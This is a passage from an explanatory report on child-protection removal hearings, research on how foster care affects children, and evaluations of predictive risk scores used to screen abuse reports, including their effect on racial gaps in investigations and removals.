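The case is evidence that a parent who knows how to ask for a review, and has a lawyer to request it, can get a different decision within a day. It also shows how much the outcome depends on who hears the case and which standard that person applies. One case can't show how often judges send children home. If New York City's judges send home as many children as the lawyers suing the city claim, the hearings there are a real check and the agency is removing too many children, but that claim comes from one side of a lawsuit.

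Where judges return few children, one possible explanation is that agencies remove children only when the danger is obvious and send others home before the hearing, as Virginia did with Christopher Jordan. If an agency removes 100 children and returns 15 itself, and a judge returns 5 of the other 85, the judge's return rate is only about 6 percent, even though 20 of the 100 children went home within days.

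Judges may also be deferring to a decision that officials have already carried out. The child is in foster care, most of the evidence comes from the agency, and leaving things as they are feels safer than changing them. Like a supervisor who closes a high-risk report, a judge who sends a child home risks being blamed if the child is later hurt. Because the standard of proof is low, even a judge who follows the law will keep some children in care whose parents did nothing wrong.

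A court could learn which explanation fits by comparing judges who receive similar cases in rotation. If one returns 4 percent of children and another 25 percent, the removals alone can't explain the difference. The court should then check whether the returned children were safe, since a higher return rate is an improvement only if they were. It should also check how many of the agency's allegations failed at the fuller hearing, where the standard is higher.

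Giving parents a lawyer earlier should make deference less likely. The Pennsylvania manual argues that early appointment reduces later delays and gets parents more involved in planning services, but presents this as good practice rather than a research finding. Comparing parents who arrive with a lawyer to those who don't could be misleading, because those with a lawyer may have more money or weaker cases against them. A county could make a fairer comparison by providing lawyers before the first hearing in some courtrooms and not yet in others, then comparing how many children went home, how soon, and whether anyone hurt them afterward.

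### What the judge can and can't examine

The Pennsylvania manual sums up the judge's safety analysis as "Threat + Vulnerability – Protective Capacity = Unsafe Child", which is a checklist rather than a calculation. In the girl's case, the threat is that her mother drinks and leaves the children alone. They are vulnerable because one is six and the other is a baby. Protective capacity is what the adults can do about the threat. If the children's aunt moves in on Thursday night, the judge may be able to send them home on Friday, even though the family's history and most of what went into its score of 16 have not changed.

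The hearing can therefore correct a mistake about the family, such as a wrong account of how long the children were alone. It normally can't correct a mistake about which reports the county chose to investigate, because none of the required findings concerns that choice. The girl and her brother were alone on Tuesday evening whether the caseworker visited because of a score, a nurse or chance. Sending children back to a dangerous home because the county had a poor reason for investigating would not protect them.

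Suppose 40 reports concern equally dangerous homes, and the county investigates only the 20 with high scores. A judge could correctly uphold a removal in all 20 cases, but nobody in the courtroom would know about the other 20 homes or be able to tell whether the formula had ranked the families unfairly. Finding that out would require comparing many reports, including those the county closed.

### Signs that the hearing was a formality

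A reviewer can check the order against the recording, or the minutes that Pennsylvania requires if nobody made one. Several things should cause concern:

- Nobody asked what would let the child go home that day. Texas Children's Commission's *Courts Catalyzing Change Preliminary Protective Hearing Bench Card* (2025) has judges ask this directly, and also whether the child would be safe if a particular person left the home or moved in.
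- The parents had no lawyer, or met one only minutes beforehand, and the judge did not discuss a short delay or a second hearing.
- The order repeats the standard sentence about the child's welfare without a single fact about this child. Identical wording in the orders for several families is worse.
- The judge excused the agency from trying to prevent the removal because of the emergency, although it had known the family for years. The Pennsylvania manual expects this finding mostly when the family was new to the agency. It deserves particular scrutiny in a high-scoring family, which the agency usually knows well.
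- The agency relied on a written report, and the caseworker who wrote it did not testify or answer questions.
- The judge did not ask about the relatives whose names appear in the agency's file.
- The computer file shows that someone completed the findings before the hearing began.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A hearing about an abandoned newborn, for example, may take five minutes because there is nothing to dispute. An innocent explanation would be much harder to find if the same signs appeared in most of a court's cases and the judge almost never sent a child home.

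## What separation does to a child, and whether return repairs it

If the judge at Friday's hearing sends the hungry girl and her baby brother home, their mother regains custody that afternoon, but the children will still have spent three nights away from her. Every removal, even one that saves a child's life, is irreversible in the narrow sense that a court can end the separation but can't change the fact that it happened.

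Separation may help or harm the child later in life, and the effects may fade or last. Permanently ending parental rights is a further legal step that happens much later, and in many cases never happens.

### Comparing strict and lenient investigators

People who spent time in foster care do badly on average. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) reports that they make up nearly 20 percent of American prisoners under 30. Most had already lived through abuse or neglect, so this doesn't show that foster care made them worse off. A simple comparison can also make removal look better than it is for a child in a borderline case, if agencies mainly remove the children who gain most from it.

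Removing children at random to study the effects would be unethical, so Doyle relied on the way Illinois assigned its cases. Investigators on each local team took new families in turn, so which investigator a family got was largely a matter of chance, and some investigators' cases ended in removal more often than others'. Doyle measured each investigator's strictness by comparing her removal rate with her colleagues' rate in similar areas, leaving out the group of cases that included the family he was studying. He excluded sexual abuse cases, which went to specialists. He also checked whether strict investigators received different kinds of families, and found that the child's age, sex and race, the allegation and the source of the report barely predicted the investigator's strictness.

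The effect of removal then follows from a division:

effect of removal = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

Here Y₁ is the share of children assigned to a strict investigator who had some outcome, such as a later arrest, and Y₀ is the share among children assigned to a lenient one. R₁ and R₀ are the corresponding shares who entered foster care.

*Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2008) compares children whose investigators were lenient (at the 10th percentile of strictness) with those whose investigators were strict (at the 90th). The removal rate was 14 percent with lenient investigators and 21 percent with strict ones, and the share of children later arrested as adults rose from 25 to 28 percent. If strictness affects children only through removal, the seven extra removals per 100 children must account for the three extra adults arrested, so removal raised the chance of arrest by about 43 percentage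 points (3 ÷ 7). Doyle's estimate from the full data was 39 points.

The result applies only to children whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would leave at home. Every investigator would remove a toddler who has cigarette burns and whose parent threatens to burn the child again, so the method cannot measure how removal affects that child. The method is most useful for disputed cases, which are also the ones a new policy is most likely to change.

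The method could fail if strict investigators also treated families differently in other ways, for example by sending more parents to drug treatment. The estimate would then mix the effects of treatment with those of removal. Doyle also assumed that a strict investigator would remove every child whom a lenient colleague would. That might be wrong if one investigator worries most about drugs and another about bruises. In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, a study of foster care in Michigan, Gross and Baron (2021) point out that a weaker assumption is enough. Stricter investigators need only be generally at least as likely as lenient ones to remove any given child.

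### Worse outcomes in Illinois

Both Illinois studies cover mainly school-age children from families who had received public assistance. Agencies first investigated these children's cases in the 1990s and early 2000s. Doyle estimated that removal left children in borderline cases much worse off.

| Outcome | Average for all children studied | Estimated effect of removal | Approximate 95 percent range |
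|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile court appearance (Chicago area) | 17 percent | 35 points higher | 8 to 62 points higher |
| Birth before adulthood (girls) | 35 percent | 29 points higher | 4 points lower to 63 higher |
| Earnings per quarter, ages 18 to 28 | $1,044 | $1,296 lower | $69 to $2,523 lower |
| Adult arrest, 2000 to 2005 (outside the Chicago area) | 26 percent | 39 points higher | 3 to 75 points higher |

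The ranges, calculated from Doyle's standard errors, are too wide for the sizes of these effects to mean much. The estimated loss of earnings is larger than the average young person's total earnings. With a second statistical method, the estimated effect on adult arrests was 22 points instead of 39. Doyle urges caution about the size of the effects and concludes only that removal is unlikely to have large benefits for these children on the outcomes he measured. He had only indirect evidence on whether removal kept them safe from further abuse.

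The Illinois data also allow a rough test of whether later decisions corrected mistaken removals. If strict investigators removed more children unnecessarily, and courts or caseworkers noticed, the children they removed should have gone home sooner. But Doyle found no relationship between an investigator's strictness and how long children stayed in care. He takes this to mean that the system did not make up for strict investigators' possible mistakes with shorter stays. The test could miss some corrections, because borderline cases are only some of the children each investigator removed, and a few quick returns would barely change an average stay of about four years, but it provides no evidence that later decisions corrected errors.

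### Better outcomes in Michigan

Gross and Baron applied the same method to 242,233 Michigan investigations between 2008 and 2016 and found nearly the opposite. They followed the children, all public school students in grades 1 to 11, for up to nine years.

Without removal, 25.5 percent of children in borderline cases would have appeared in a later investigation as alleged victims of abuse or neglect. Removal lowered that share by 13.2 percentage points, or about half, and reduced confirmed maltreatment by 5.3 percentage points. Removed children also attended about 10 more days of school a year, and their math scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The math result is less certain than the others, and the estimated drop in juvenile crime was too imprecise to rely on.

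Gross and Baron found no clear sign that investigations fell because teachers and doctors stopped reporting minor concerns about children who had been in care. If they had stopped, the reports they still made should have been more serious, and investigators should have confirmed a larger share of them. If anything, investigators confirmed a smaller share, though that estimate was also imprecise.

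These children spent an average of 19 months in care, and during that time they did no better or worse than similar children who stayed at home. The improvements appeared three to five years after the removal, when most were back with their parents. Gross and Baron think this was because the parents had changed. Caseworkers had given them a plan and services such as addiction treatment or parenting classes, and a court returned the children only once it was satisfied that the home was safe. Adults who had mistreated a child were also less likely to mistreat any child years later if their first victim had entered care.

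A return can work very well, but little has had time to change at home when a child goes back after three days. The Michigan results don't show that such a child benefits. They also don't show that the separation itself helped, because the main estimate combines its effect with that of the services the parents received. Those services might have worked with the child at home. Gross and Baron conclude that reducing foster care safely would require better services for families before a removal, which suggests that Michigan was not offering those families enough at the time.

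Baron and Gross's later paper, *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (2022), also contradicts the Illinois results on adult crime. It found that placement in Michigan substantially reduced children's chances of being arrested and convicted as adults.

### Young children in Rhode Island and court cases in Sweden

In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2022) studied Rhode Island children whom the child protection agency investigated before age six. Removal raised girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a grade. The researchers found no detectable effect on boys, though there may have been one too small to detect. Differences in the children's earlier circumstances, foster homes or later schools did not seem to explain the gap between girls and boys. The researchers suggest that girls' development may respond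 more to leaving an abusive or neglectful home.

Gross and Baron criticized a 2019 version of this research because it included only cases in which the investigator had confirmed maltreatment. The same investigator decides whether to confirm an allegation and whether to seek removal, so strict and lenient investigators may end up with different kinds of confirmed cases even if they were originally assigned cases at random. When Gross and Baron limited their own data to confirmed cases, the benefits of removal looked much smaller. If the Rhode Island results have the same flaw, they could be too low or too high.

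*Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) found that court-ordered removal in Sweden substantially increased deaths among children in borderline cases. The main cause was suicide, and Helénsdotter found that the suicides happened while the children were still in care. She linked court documents on 26,579 cases to national records and compared judges instead of investigators. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges favored removal more than others. The University of Gothenburg's *Increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* also lists mental illness and crime among the risks.

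The Swedish study comes closest to the decision at a hearing after a removal because it compares judges. But a final court order for care is a much bigger step than keeping a child until the next hearing. Deaths among young people are also rare, so a few cases can greatly affect such an estimate. In *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), Helénsdotter warns against concluding that courts should stop ordering care, and says the results could be very different for placements that families accept voluntarily.

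### Why the results differ

The difference between the Illinois and Michigan results is probably not due to chance, because Gross and Baron could statistically rule out harm in Michigan as large as Doyle had found in Illinois. They think the most likely reason is what happened to children in care. At the time, foster children in Illinois stayed in care longer than those in any other state and changed homes more often than those in all but two. Agencies nationwide have since shortened stays and placed more children with relatives.

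The borderline cases may also have differed between the studies. In Doyle's samples, 16 to 27 percent of children entered foster care at some point, compared with 2 percent after any one investigation in the Michigan study. The gap is large, even though the two figures count different things. When an agency removes few children, a borderline case probably involves more danger, so the child has more to gain from leaving. Gross and Baron found less evidence for this explanation than for differences in foster care itself.

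Michigan is a better guide for an American county today than Illinois in the 1990s, because in 2015 it ranked near the middle of the states for both length of stay in foster care and the share of children who moved repeatedly between placements. But none of these studies covers Pennsylvania, and a county with long stays and frequent moves could still get results like those in Illinois. Neither state's numbers represent the effect of removal in general.

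### Children who go home within days

Most children in the Illinois and Michigan studies who entered care stayed for months or years, so the results provide little evidence about a separation that ends at the first hearing. Such separations are common. *Easy Come, Easy Go* (Sankaran and Church, 2016), a law review article that argues for fewer unnecessary removals, reports that about 25,000 children a year spent less than 30 days in foster care, roughly one in ten of the children entering care at the time. Most of them went home within two weeks, and most had stayed with strangers or in group homes or shelters.

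In April 2008, Leo Ratté's father bought him a lemonade at a Detroit Tigers baseball game without realizing it was alcoholic. Michigan's child protection agency obtained an order to remove Leo, who was seven, and the court mistakenly upheld it the next day after a short hearing. Leo slept the first night on a couch at the agency's office. The agency then placed him with foster parents he had never met, although his aunt, a licensed foster parent in Wisconsin, had driven through the night to collect him. Three days later the agency changed its mind, and the court dismissed the case soon afterward. Leo later called the day he was removed the worst day of his life.

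A couple in Albuquerque who took in children for short stays told The Marshall Project that the children usually arrived in the middle of the night, silent and terrified. One child who went home within days said being removed "felt like being kidnapped". In research that Sankaran and Church summarize, children suffered from not knowing why they had to leave, where and with whom they would live, when they would see their families and how long it would last. An adult could answer some of those questions on the first night, so an agency can reduce this distress even when the removal is necessary.

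The evidence that separation badly distresses many children is convincing, though it comes from interviews and individual cases. The evidence that a few days away causes lasting harm is much weaker. Sankaran and Church support that claim partly with Doyle's results, but his method could not separate the effects of short and long stays, and most of the children he studied who entered care stayed for more than a year. They also cite a link between having many caregivers and poorer self-control, which could partly reflect what children went through before removal. According to Sankaran and Church, Doyle found in *Causal effects of foster care* (2011) that placement made children more likely to need emergency medical care within a year of the report. That is a shorter-term outcome, but the finding may partly reflect foster parents being quicker than parents to take a child to the hospital.

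A study of short stays would have to compare children who went home within days with similar children who were never removed. This could be done where investigators take cases in turn and some carry out many more quickly reversed removals than others. Until someone does that study, it would be wrong to tell a parent that three nights away will damage a child for life, or that the child will be fine.

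A short stay also doesn't prove that the removal was a mistake, though a high number of short stays is a good reason to read the case files. If a mother is unconscious in the hospital on Tuesday and her sister arrives on Thursday to take the child, the system has worked as it should. Sankaran and Church accept that some short stays are necessary, but they note that Arkansas's own agency told the federal government that most of its short-stay children should never have entered care.

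### Children left in danger

Wrongly leaving a child at home can be as irreversible as wrongly removing one, because the child may suffer a permanent injury or die. Doyle cites about 1,400 deaths a year that federal officials attributed directly to child abuse in the early 2000s. Grimon and Mills warn that failing to investigate can also lead to deaths, and their Colorado trial found fewer hospital admissions for injuries when screeners had a risk score. In Michigan, about one in four children in borderline cases would have appeared in another investigation if they had stayed at home, and nearly one in ten would have been a confirmed victim again. A county that counted only wrongful removals would record no errors if it never removed a child, so it also has to count the children who were harmed after it left them at home.

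### What a hearing on the third day can correct

The hearing can prevent most of a long separation. If a child who was safe at home would otherwise have spent 19 months in care, the average in the Michigan study, a judge who sends the child home on the third day prevents more than 99 percent of that time apart. But the child has already been through the first three days, which may be among the most frightening.

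| Mistake | What the judge can still do | What the judge can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials removed a child who was safe | Send the child home | The nights away and the child's fear |
| The agency placed the child with strangers although a relative was available | Order a move to the relative and more visits with the parents | The first placement, and the disruption of another move |
| An investigator left a child in danger at home | Nothing, because there was no removal to review | Any injury that happens before someone makes a new report |
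| The judge at the first hearing kept a safe child in care | Correct it at a later hearing | The additional weeks or months apart |

The hearing reviews only removals. It can be a good safeguard against long, unnecessary stays in foster care, but it does nothing for a child whom the agency wrongly left at home.

When a removal can wait a few hours, the child's distress in the first days of separation is one more reason to ask a judge first. This reason does not depend on the Illinois results or on proof of lasting damage. When a child is in immediate danger, waiting could cause the worse of the two irreversible harms.

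A reviewer should record more about a quick return than that the court fixed an error. The file should show how many nights the child was away, where the child slept, whether siblings stayed together, when the child first spoke to a parent, and what had changed at home by the time of the return. If nothing had changed and the judge still found the home safe, the reviewer should ask why officials removed the child. If the agency sent the child back to a real danger, the reviewer should check what it did afterward to keep the child safe.

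## Whether the score changes who is removed

The time a child spends in care cannot be undone, so it matters whether a screening score leads to more removals, prevents some or changes which children are removed. Allegheny County says its investigators never see the score. If so, the score can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

### What 100 extra investigations would do

In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, 3 percent of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days. If a preset sent 100 more reports to investigation, a first estimate would be 3 more removals. That estimate makes four assumptions:

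- Each report concerns one child. The county's average is 2.24, which would mean 224 children and about 7 removals.
- The added families are as likely to lose a child as the families the agency already investigates.
- None of these children would have entered care if the agency had closed the reports.
- The agency does not drop other investigations to make room.

Removal follows investigation more often in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 general reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Within three months, at least one child had been removed in 9.2 percent of the reports that the county investigated, and in 5.4 percent of all reports, including those it closed without investigating. The county investigated 44.4 percent of all reports, which implies that a removal also followed about 2.4 percent of the closed ones, perhaps because somebody called again. If the county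 investigated 100 more reports, about 7 more, rather than 9, would therefore end in a removal.

Even 7 may be too many. Screeners investigate the reports that look most serious, so a report they were ready to close is probably less likely to end in removal. But a preset adds high-scoring families, whose risk of removal is above average. And if the agency has no spare staff, each added investigation replaces another one, which might itself have led to a removal. The net change is:

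change in removals = a × (h₁ − h₀) − d × (k₁ − k₀)

Here a is the number of reports the preset adds and d is the number the agency drops. For the added reports, h₁ is the share that end in removal if the agency investigates and h₀ is the share if it does not. For the dropped reports, k₁ and k₀ are the same two shares. The last two rows of this table use invented rates.

| Assumptions for 100 added reports | Removals added | Removals avoided | Net change |
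|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado average of 3 percent; no removals without an investigation; nothing dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 more |
| Allegheny averages of 9.2 and 2.4 percent; nothing dropped | 7 | 0 | 7 more |
| High-scoring families, 15 percent if investigated and 5 percent if not; 100 low-scoring reports dropped, 2 and 1 percent | 10 | 1 | 9 more |
| High-scoring families whom the agency visited recently, 4 and 3 percent; 100 other reports dropped, 3 and 1 percent | 1 | 2 | 1 fewer |

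The case in the last row is plausible. Grimon and Mills found that the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report, so another visit might reveal little.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' data from Allegheny contain about 8,200 general reports a year. If 24 percent qualify for the high-risk label, and the label raises the share investigated from 58 to 71 percent, the county would investigate about 255 more high-scoring reports a year. At 9 extra removals per 100 of these added investigations, about 23 more reports a year would end in a removal, a 5 percent increase on the total of roughly 440. At 1 fewer per 100, the total would fall by 2 or 3. This rough estimate combines figures from different versions of the AFST, but it suggests that the effect on the total is small and could be an increase or a decrease.

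It also covers only the first three months. An investigation that gets a mother into treatment may prevent a removal the following year.

### The Colorado trial

The best way to measure a score's effect is to show it to staff for some families, chosen at random, and withhold it for others. Grimon and Mills did this from November 1, 2020, to March 29, 2022. A computer assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it appeared in a report. Teams could look up the score for households in one group, but the same screen showed no score for the other. Each household kept its assignment throughout the trial, even if someone reported it again.

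The final sample was 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The researchers left out about a third of the children the computer had assigned, including some whose relatives were already in the trial and 238 whose original assignment had been overwritten by a software error. The two groups looked similar at the start, including their earlier hospital visits.

The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted visits starting 30 days after the report. They combined six kinds of visit into a "harm index": high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, maltreatment confirmed by a doctor, and deliberate injuries. They put all six on a common scale with equal weight so that rare but serious events would count.

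| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | 21 percent lower | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | 13 percent lower | 0.112 |
| Share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index | 1.5 percent | 60 percent lower | 0.004 |

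A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. The harm index is just under that threshold, while the fall in injuries, the trial's most quoted result, is just over it. All six kinds of visit fell, so chance is a less likely explanation than any one of those falls would suggest alone.

The agency investigated about the same share of reports whether or not teams had access to the score, so the benefit seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. When teams had access, investigators recorded an injury for about 11 percent of the children they were sent to see, compared with 6 percent when teams did not. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was lower when teams had access, though that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

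The score's effect on removals is hard to predict. Investigators who find more injured children may remove more of them at first, while children who are safer may be less likely to enter care later. Grimon and Mills detected no effect on removals, but their trial was far too small to settle the question. Only 2.2 percent of the children, about 103, entered care. If the two groups were equal in size, a 15 percent change would be a difference of about 8 children, which chance could easily produce. Grimon and Mills calculate that they had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a change that large.

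A trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it would need about 57,000 children at the same removal rate, 12 times as many as this one, and more because siblings tend to enter care together. Detecting a 5 percent change would take more than half a million. No single county is likely to run a trial that large. Because this trial was so small, its finding of "no detectable effect" is weak evidence that the score leaves removals unchanged.

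The researchers registered the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. Choosing a measure after seeing the data can make a result look stronger than it is, but the researchers got similar results when they combined the visits in several other ways.

Only 170 of the children were Black. Among low-scoring children, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, but when teams had the score, they investigated both groups at similar rates. The gap is large, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The trial also took place in a county that is 92 percent white, so its results may not apply to Allegheny, where about half of reports involve a Black child.

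Earlier versions of the paper reported that gaps in harm between groups of children had narrowed, and that the change was highly significant. That result came from a problem with a statistical command. The corrected estimates still suggest that the gaps narrowed by 50 to 80 percent, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change. A 2023 table from Allegheny County still marks the older hospital result as statistically significant.

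The tool's developers were also closely involved in the study. Rhema Vaithianathan's center built the tool, ran the random assignment and gave the researchers the scores, and the study belongs to a research program that she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead. This is a reason for an unconnected team to repeat the study. The developers' involvement is less of a concern for the hospital results than it would be for a survey of users, because the outcomes came from the state hospital association's records.

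### The Douglas County trial

Teams' decisions changed little in the Douglas County trial run by Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues. The researchers estimated that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

Grimon and Mills could not show whether the score changed what happened to children later, because they assigned access to it by team each day instead of by family, so a family reported again could meet a team with different access. If half of teams had access, there was a 75 percent chance that at least one team saw the score of a family with two reports, and an 88 percent chance for a family with three. Teams would have seen scores for nearly all the families with the most reports, who are also the most likely to lose a child, leaving few families for comparison. The pandemic also disrupted the trial,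 and Grimon and Mills say it had too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes.

### Before and after in Allegheny

Allegheny introduced its tool for every general report at once, so researchers there have had to compare families before and after August 2016. Any other change around that time can look like an effect of the score.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compares about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. Its main method, an interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether the outcome jumps or changes direction when the tool is introduced. This is better than comparing two averages because it does not count an existing decline as an effect of the tool.

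The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By that measure, accuracy rose, but part of the gain faded. Slightly more of the children whose reports staff closed may have had another report within 60 days. The share of children whose reports the county investigated stopped falling.

When the county introduced the AFST, it also changed the rule on home visits, called field screens. Staff had been required to make one before closing a report about a family with a child under seven, and the new rule lowered that age to four. Because the two changes started together, a time series cannot separate their effects. The small loss of accuracy was greatest among children aged four to six, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that the new home visit rule may be the reason.

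The 2019 evaluation did not measure removals, but a later one by the same researchers did. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a 2023 summary of the later evaluation, compares the same earlier period with October 2019 to March 2021. The group from the later period contains about 20,000 children. Removals within six months were significantly lower after the county introduced the tool, at every level of risk. For abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, the fall was smaller and not significant.

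That sounds like good evidence that the tool reduced removals, but there are three problems with it.

The evaluators' list of questions defines the outcome as a *new* report that led to an investigation and a removal, so a child whom the county removed during the original investigation would not count. If the AFST had caused more removals during that first investigation, this measure could have fallen, because a child already in foster care cannot be removed from home again.

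The pandemic began about five months into the later period. It closed schools, changed who called the hotline and slowed the courts. The evaluators adjusted for changes over time, but no adjustment can fully remove these effects.

A statistically significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not prove that the two falls differ. There are fewer abuse reports, so a fall of the same size would be harder to detect among them. The evaluators would need to test the difference directly, and the summary includes no such test.

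The share of investigated children who got a service case fell 20 percent for general reports and 18.4 percent for abuse reports, the comparison group. If general reports would have followed the same path as abuse reports without the AFST, more than nine-tenths of their drop had some other cause. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the tool was sending investigators to families who did not need help. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a 2023 working paper covering a different period, found that the share had risen. In April 2024 the county called the evidence on case openings inconclusive.

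### The racial gap in removals

The strongest evidence on removals in Allegheny concerns the gap between Black and white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' June 2023 working paper, the gap in removals among investigated general reports fell from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points, or by 73 percent. The county repeated the 73 percent figure in 2024. In the version published in July 2026, the estimated reduction is 48 percent, and this estimate deserves more weight.

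The published version counts removals after all general reports, including those the county closed. This is a better test because the AFST changes which families the county investigates. Comparing only investigated families before and after the AFST was introduced would mix the score's effect with a change in the kind of family investigated.

To allow for other changes in the county, the researchers subtracted the change in the gap for abuse reports, using data from 2015 to 2019. Their unadjusted results imply these gaps in the share of reports followed by a removal within three months:

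| Type of report | Black–white gap before the AFST | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points smaller |
| Abuse | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 0.2 points smaller |

Subtracting one change from the other leaves about 1.6 points, allowing for rounding. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the source of the report and the children's ages, the researchers estimated a fall of 1.7 points. This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent range runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1. A simple before-and-after comparison of general reports since 2010 gives a much more precise estimate of 1.9 points, but it has no comparison group.

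In the same unadjusted results, the removal rate following general reports fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for white children after the AFST came into use. Since about half of reports involve a Black child, these figures don't suggest that total removals rose.

The timing is consistent with the score having narrowed the gap, which fell sharply in 2016. The drop was concentrated in high-scoring reports, for which the software presets an investigation. A general effort to treat families more equally would probably have affected other reports as well.

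Abuse reports are an imperfect comparison, though. Caregiver drug or alcohol use appears in 21.5 percent of general reports but only 3.5 percent of abuse reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities. If it led to more removals of white children after general reports, the racial gap would have narrowed for those reports but not for abuse reports, even without a score. The researchers adjusted for drug concerns, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also had only about a year and a half of abuse reports from before the AFST, because older ones had been erased.

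A bigger reason for doubt is that the estimated effect on removals looks too large for the change in screening that supposedly caused it. The gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 percentage points. If 9.2 percent of the affected investigations ended in removal, and 2.4 percent of the children would have been removed anyway, the gap in removals should have shrunk by only about 0.2 points (3.3 × 0.068). The estimated fall was 1.7 points, which would require more than half of the affected investigations to end in a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

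High-scoring families are more likely than average to lose a child, so the true figure could be above 0.2, but it is hard to get close to 1.7 without assuming that something also changed after screening. A Michigan study by Jason Baron and colleagues, as reported by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that hotline screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of the gap in foster care that differences in children's risk could not explain. Michigan's system is different, but if screeners there cause so little of the gap, a tool that only screeners use would probably not close half of it.

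The AFST most likely narrowed the removal gap somewhat, but by less than the headline estimate. Both a small narrowing and no effect are well within the published range.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at removals that followed a closed report. Before the AFST, 1.5 percent of all general reports about white children were closed and then followed by a removal within six months. Afterward, 1.2 percent were. For Black children, the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. The researchers treat these as missed cases, so they read the fall as an improvement. That reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the removals were right. A county that removed children too readily could lower this share by investigating those families sooner.

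### How a higher score can go with a smaller gap

These tools have raised concerns about race from the start. More than half of Black children in the United States go through an investigation, twice the proportion for white children, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research lab's account of a study by Cheng and colleagues. A 2022 Associated Press story republished by the Pulitzer Center said the study found that, if the AFST had made the decisions alone, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children reported.

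That result is consistent with the finding that the gap narrowed. In an invented example, a county receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children, and 40 of the Black children and 20 of the white children have high scores.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without a score | 60 (30 high-scoring, 30 others) | 40 (10 high-scoring, 30 others) | 20 |
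| The score alone, high scores only | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff with the score | 55 (34 high-scoring, 21 others) | 45 (17 high-scoring, 28 others) | 10 |

Without a score, staff investigate 75 percent of Black children who would score high but 50 percent of such white children, and they treat low-risk children differently by race too. With a score, they investigate 85 percent of high-scoring children and 35 percent of the rest, whatever their race. The total stays at 100 investigations. The racial gap in investigation rates halves because staff treat children with similar scores alike, even though Black children score higher on average.

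Something like this seems to have happened in Allegheny. Among high-scoring reports, the racial gap in investigations fell by 6 percentage points, or 65 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared 29 screeners who had worked both with and without the tool, and found that those with unusually wide gaps had moved closer to the other screeners.

In the invented county, the remaining gap of 10 comes entirely from the difference in scores. The gap is justified if that difference reflects real danger, but if it reflects past bias in arrests, reports or removals, the county has replaced its screeners' unequal treatment with unequal treatment already present in the records. The ACLU auditors' criticism of the formula therefore still matters even if the AFST narrowed the overall gap.

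Whether a score narrows the gap also depends on how staff decide without it. If screeners in another county already treated families with similar records alike, a score could not improve on that, and a preset might push their decisions toward the formula's wider gap. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff chose to investigate without it.

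Oregon dropped its screening tool in June 2022. Grimon and Mills cite it as an example of states holding back from such tools over concerns about bias built into the data. Those concerns were reasonable given the evidence at the time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found in 2019 that the gain in accuracy faded faster for Black children in Allegheny, and that the AFST did more to stop the decline in investigations for Black children than for white children. Studies that found narrower racial gaps were only beginning to appear.

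The later evidence makes it less likely that such scores inevitably widen racial gaps, but it cannot show whether Oregon was wrong to withdraw its tool, because Oregon had its own formula, staff and rules for using the score. To measure the tool's effect, the state would have had to compare its screeners' decisions with and without the score, then follow the children long enough to see who entered foster care.
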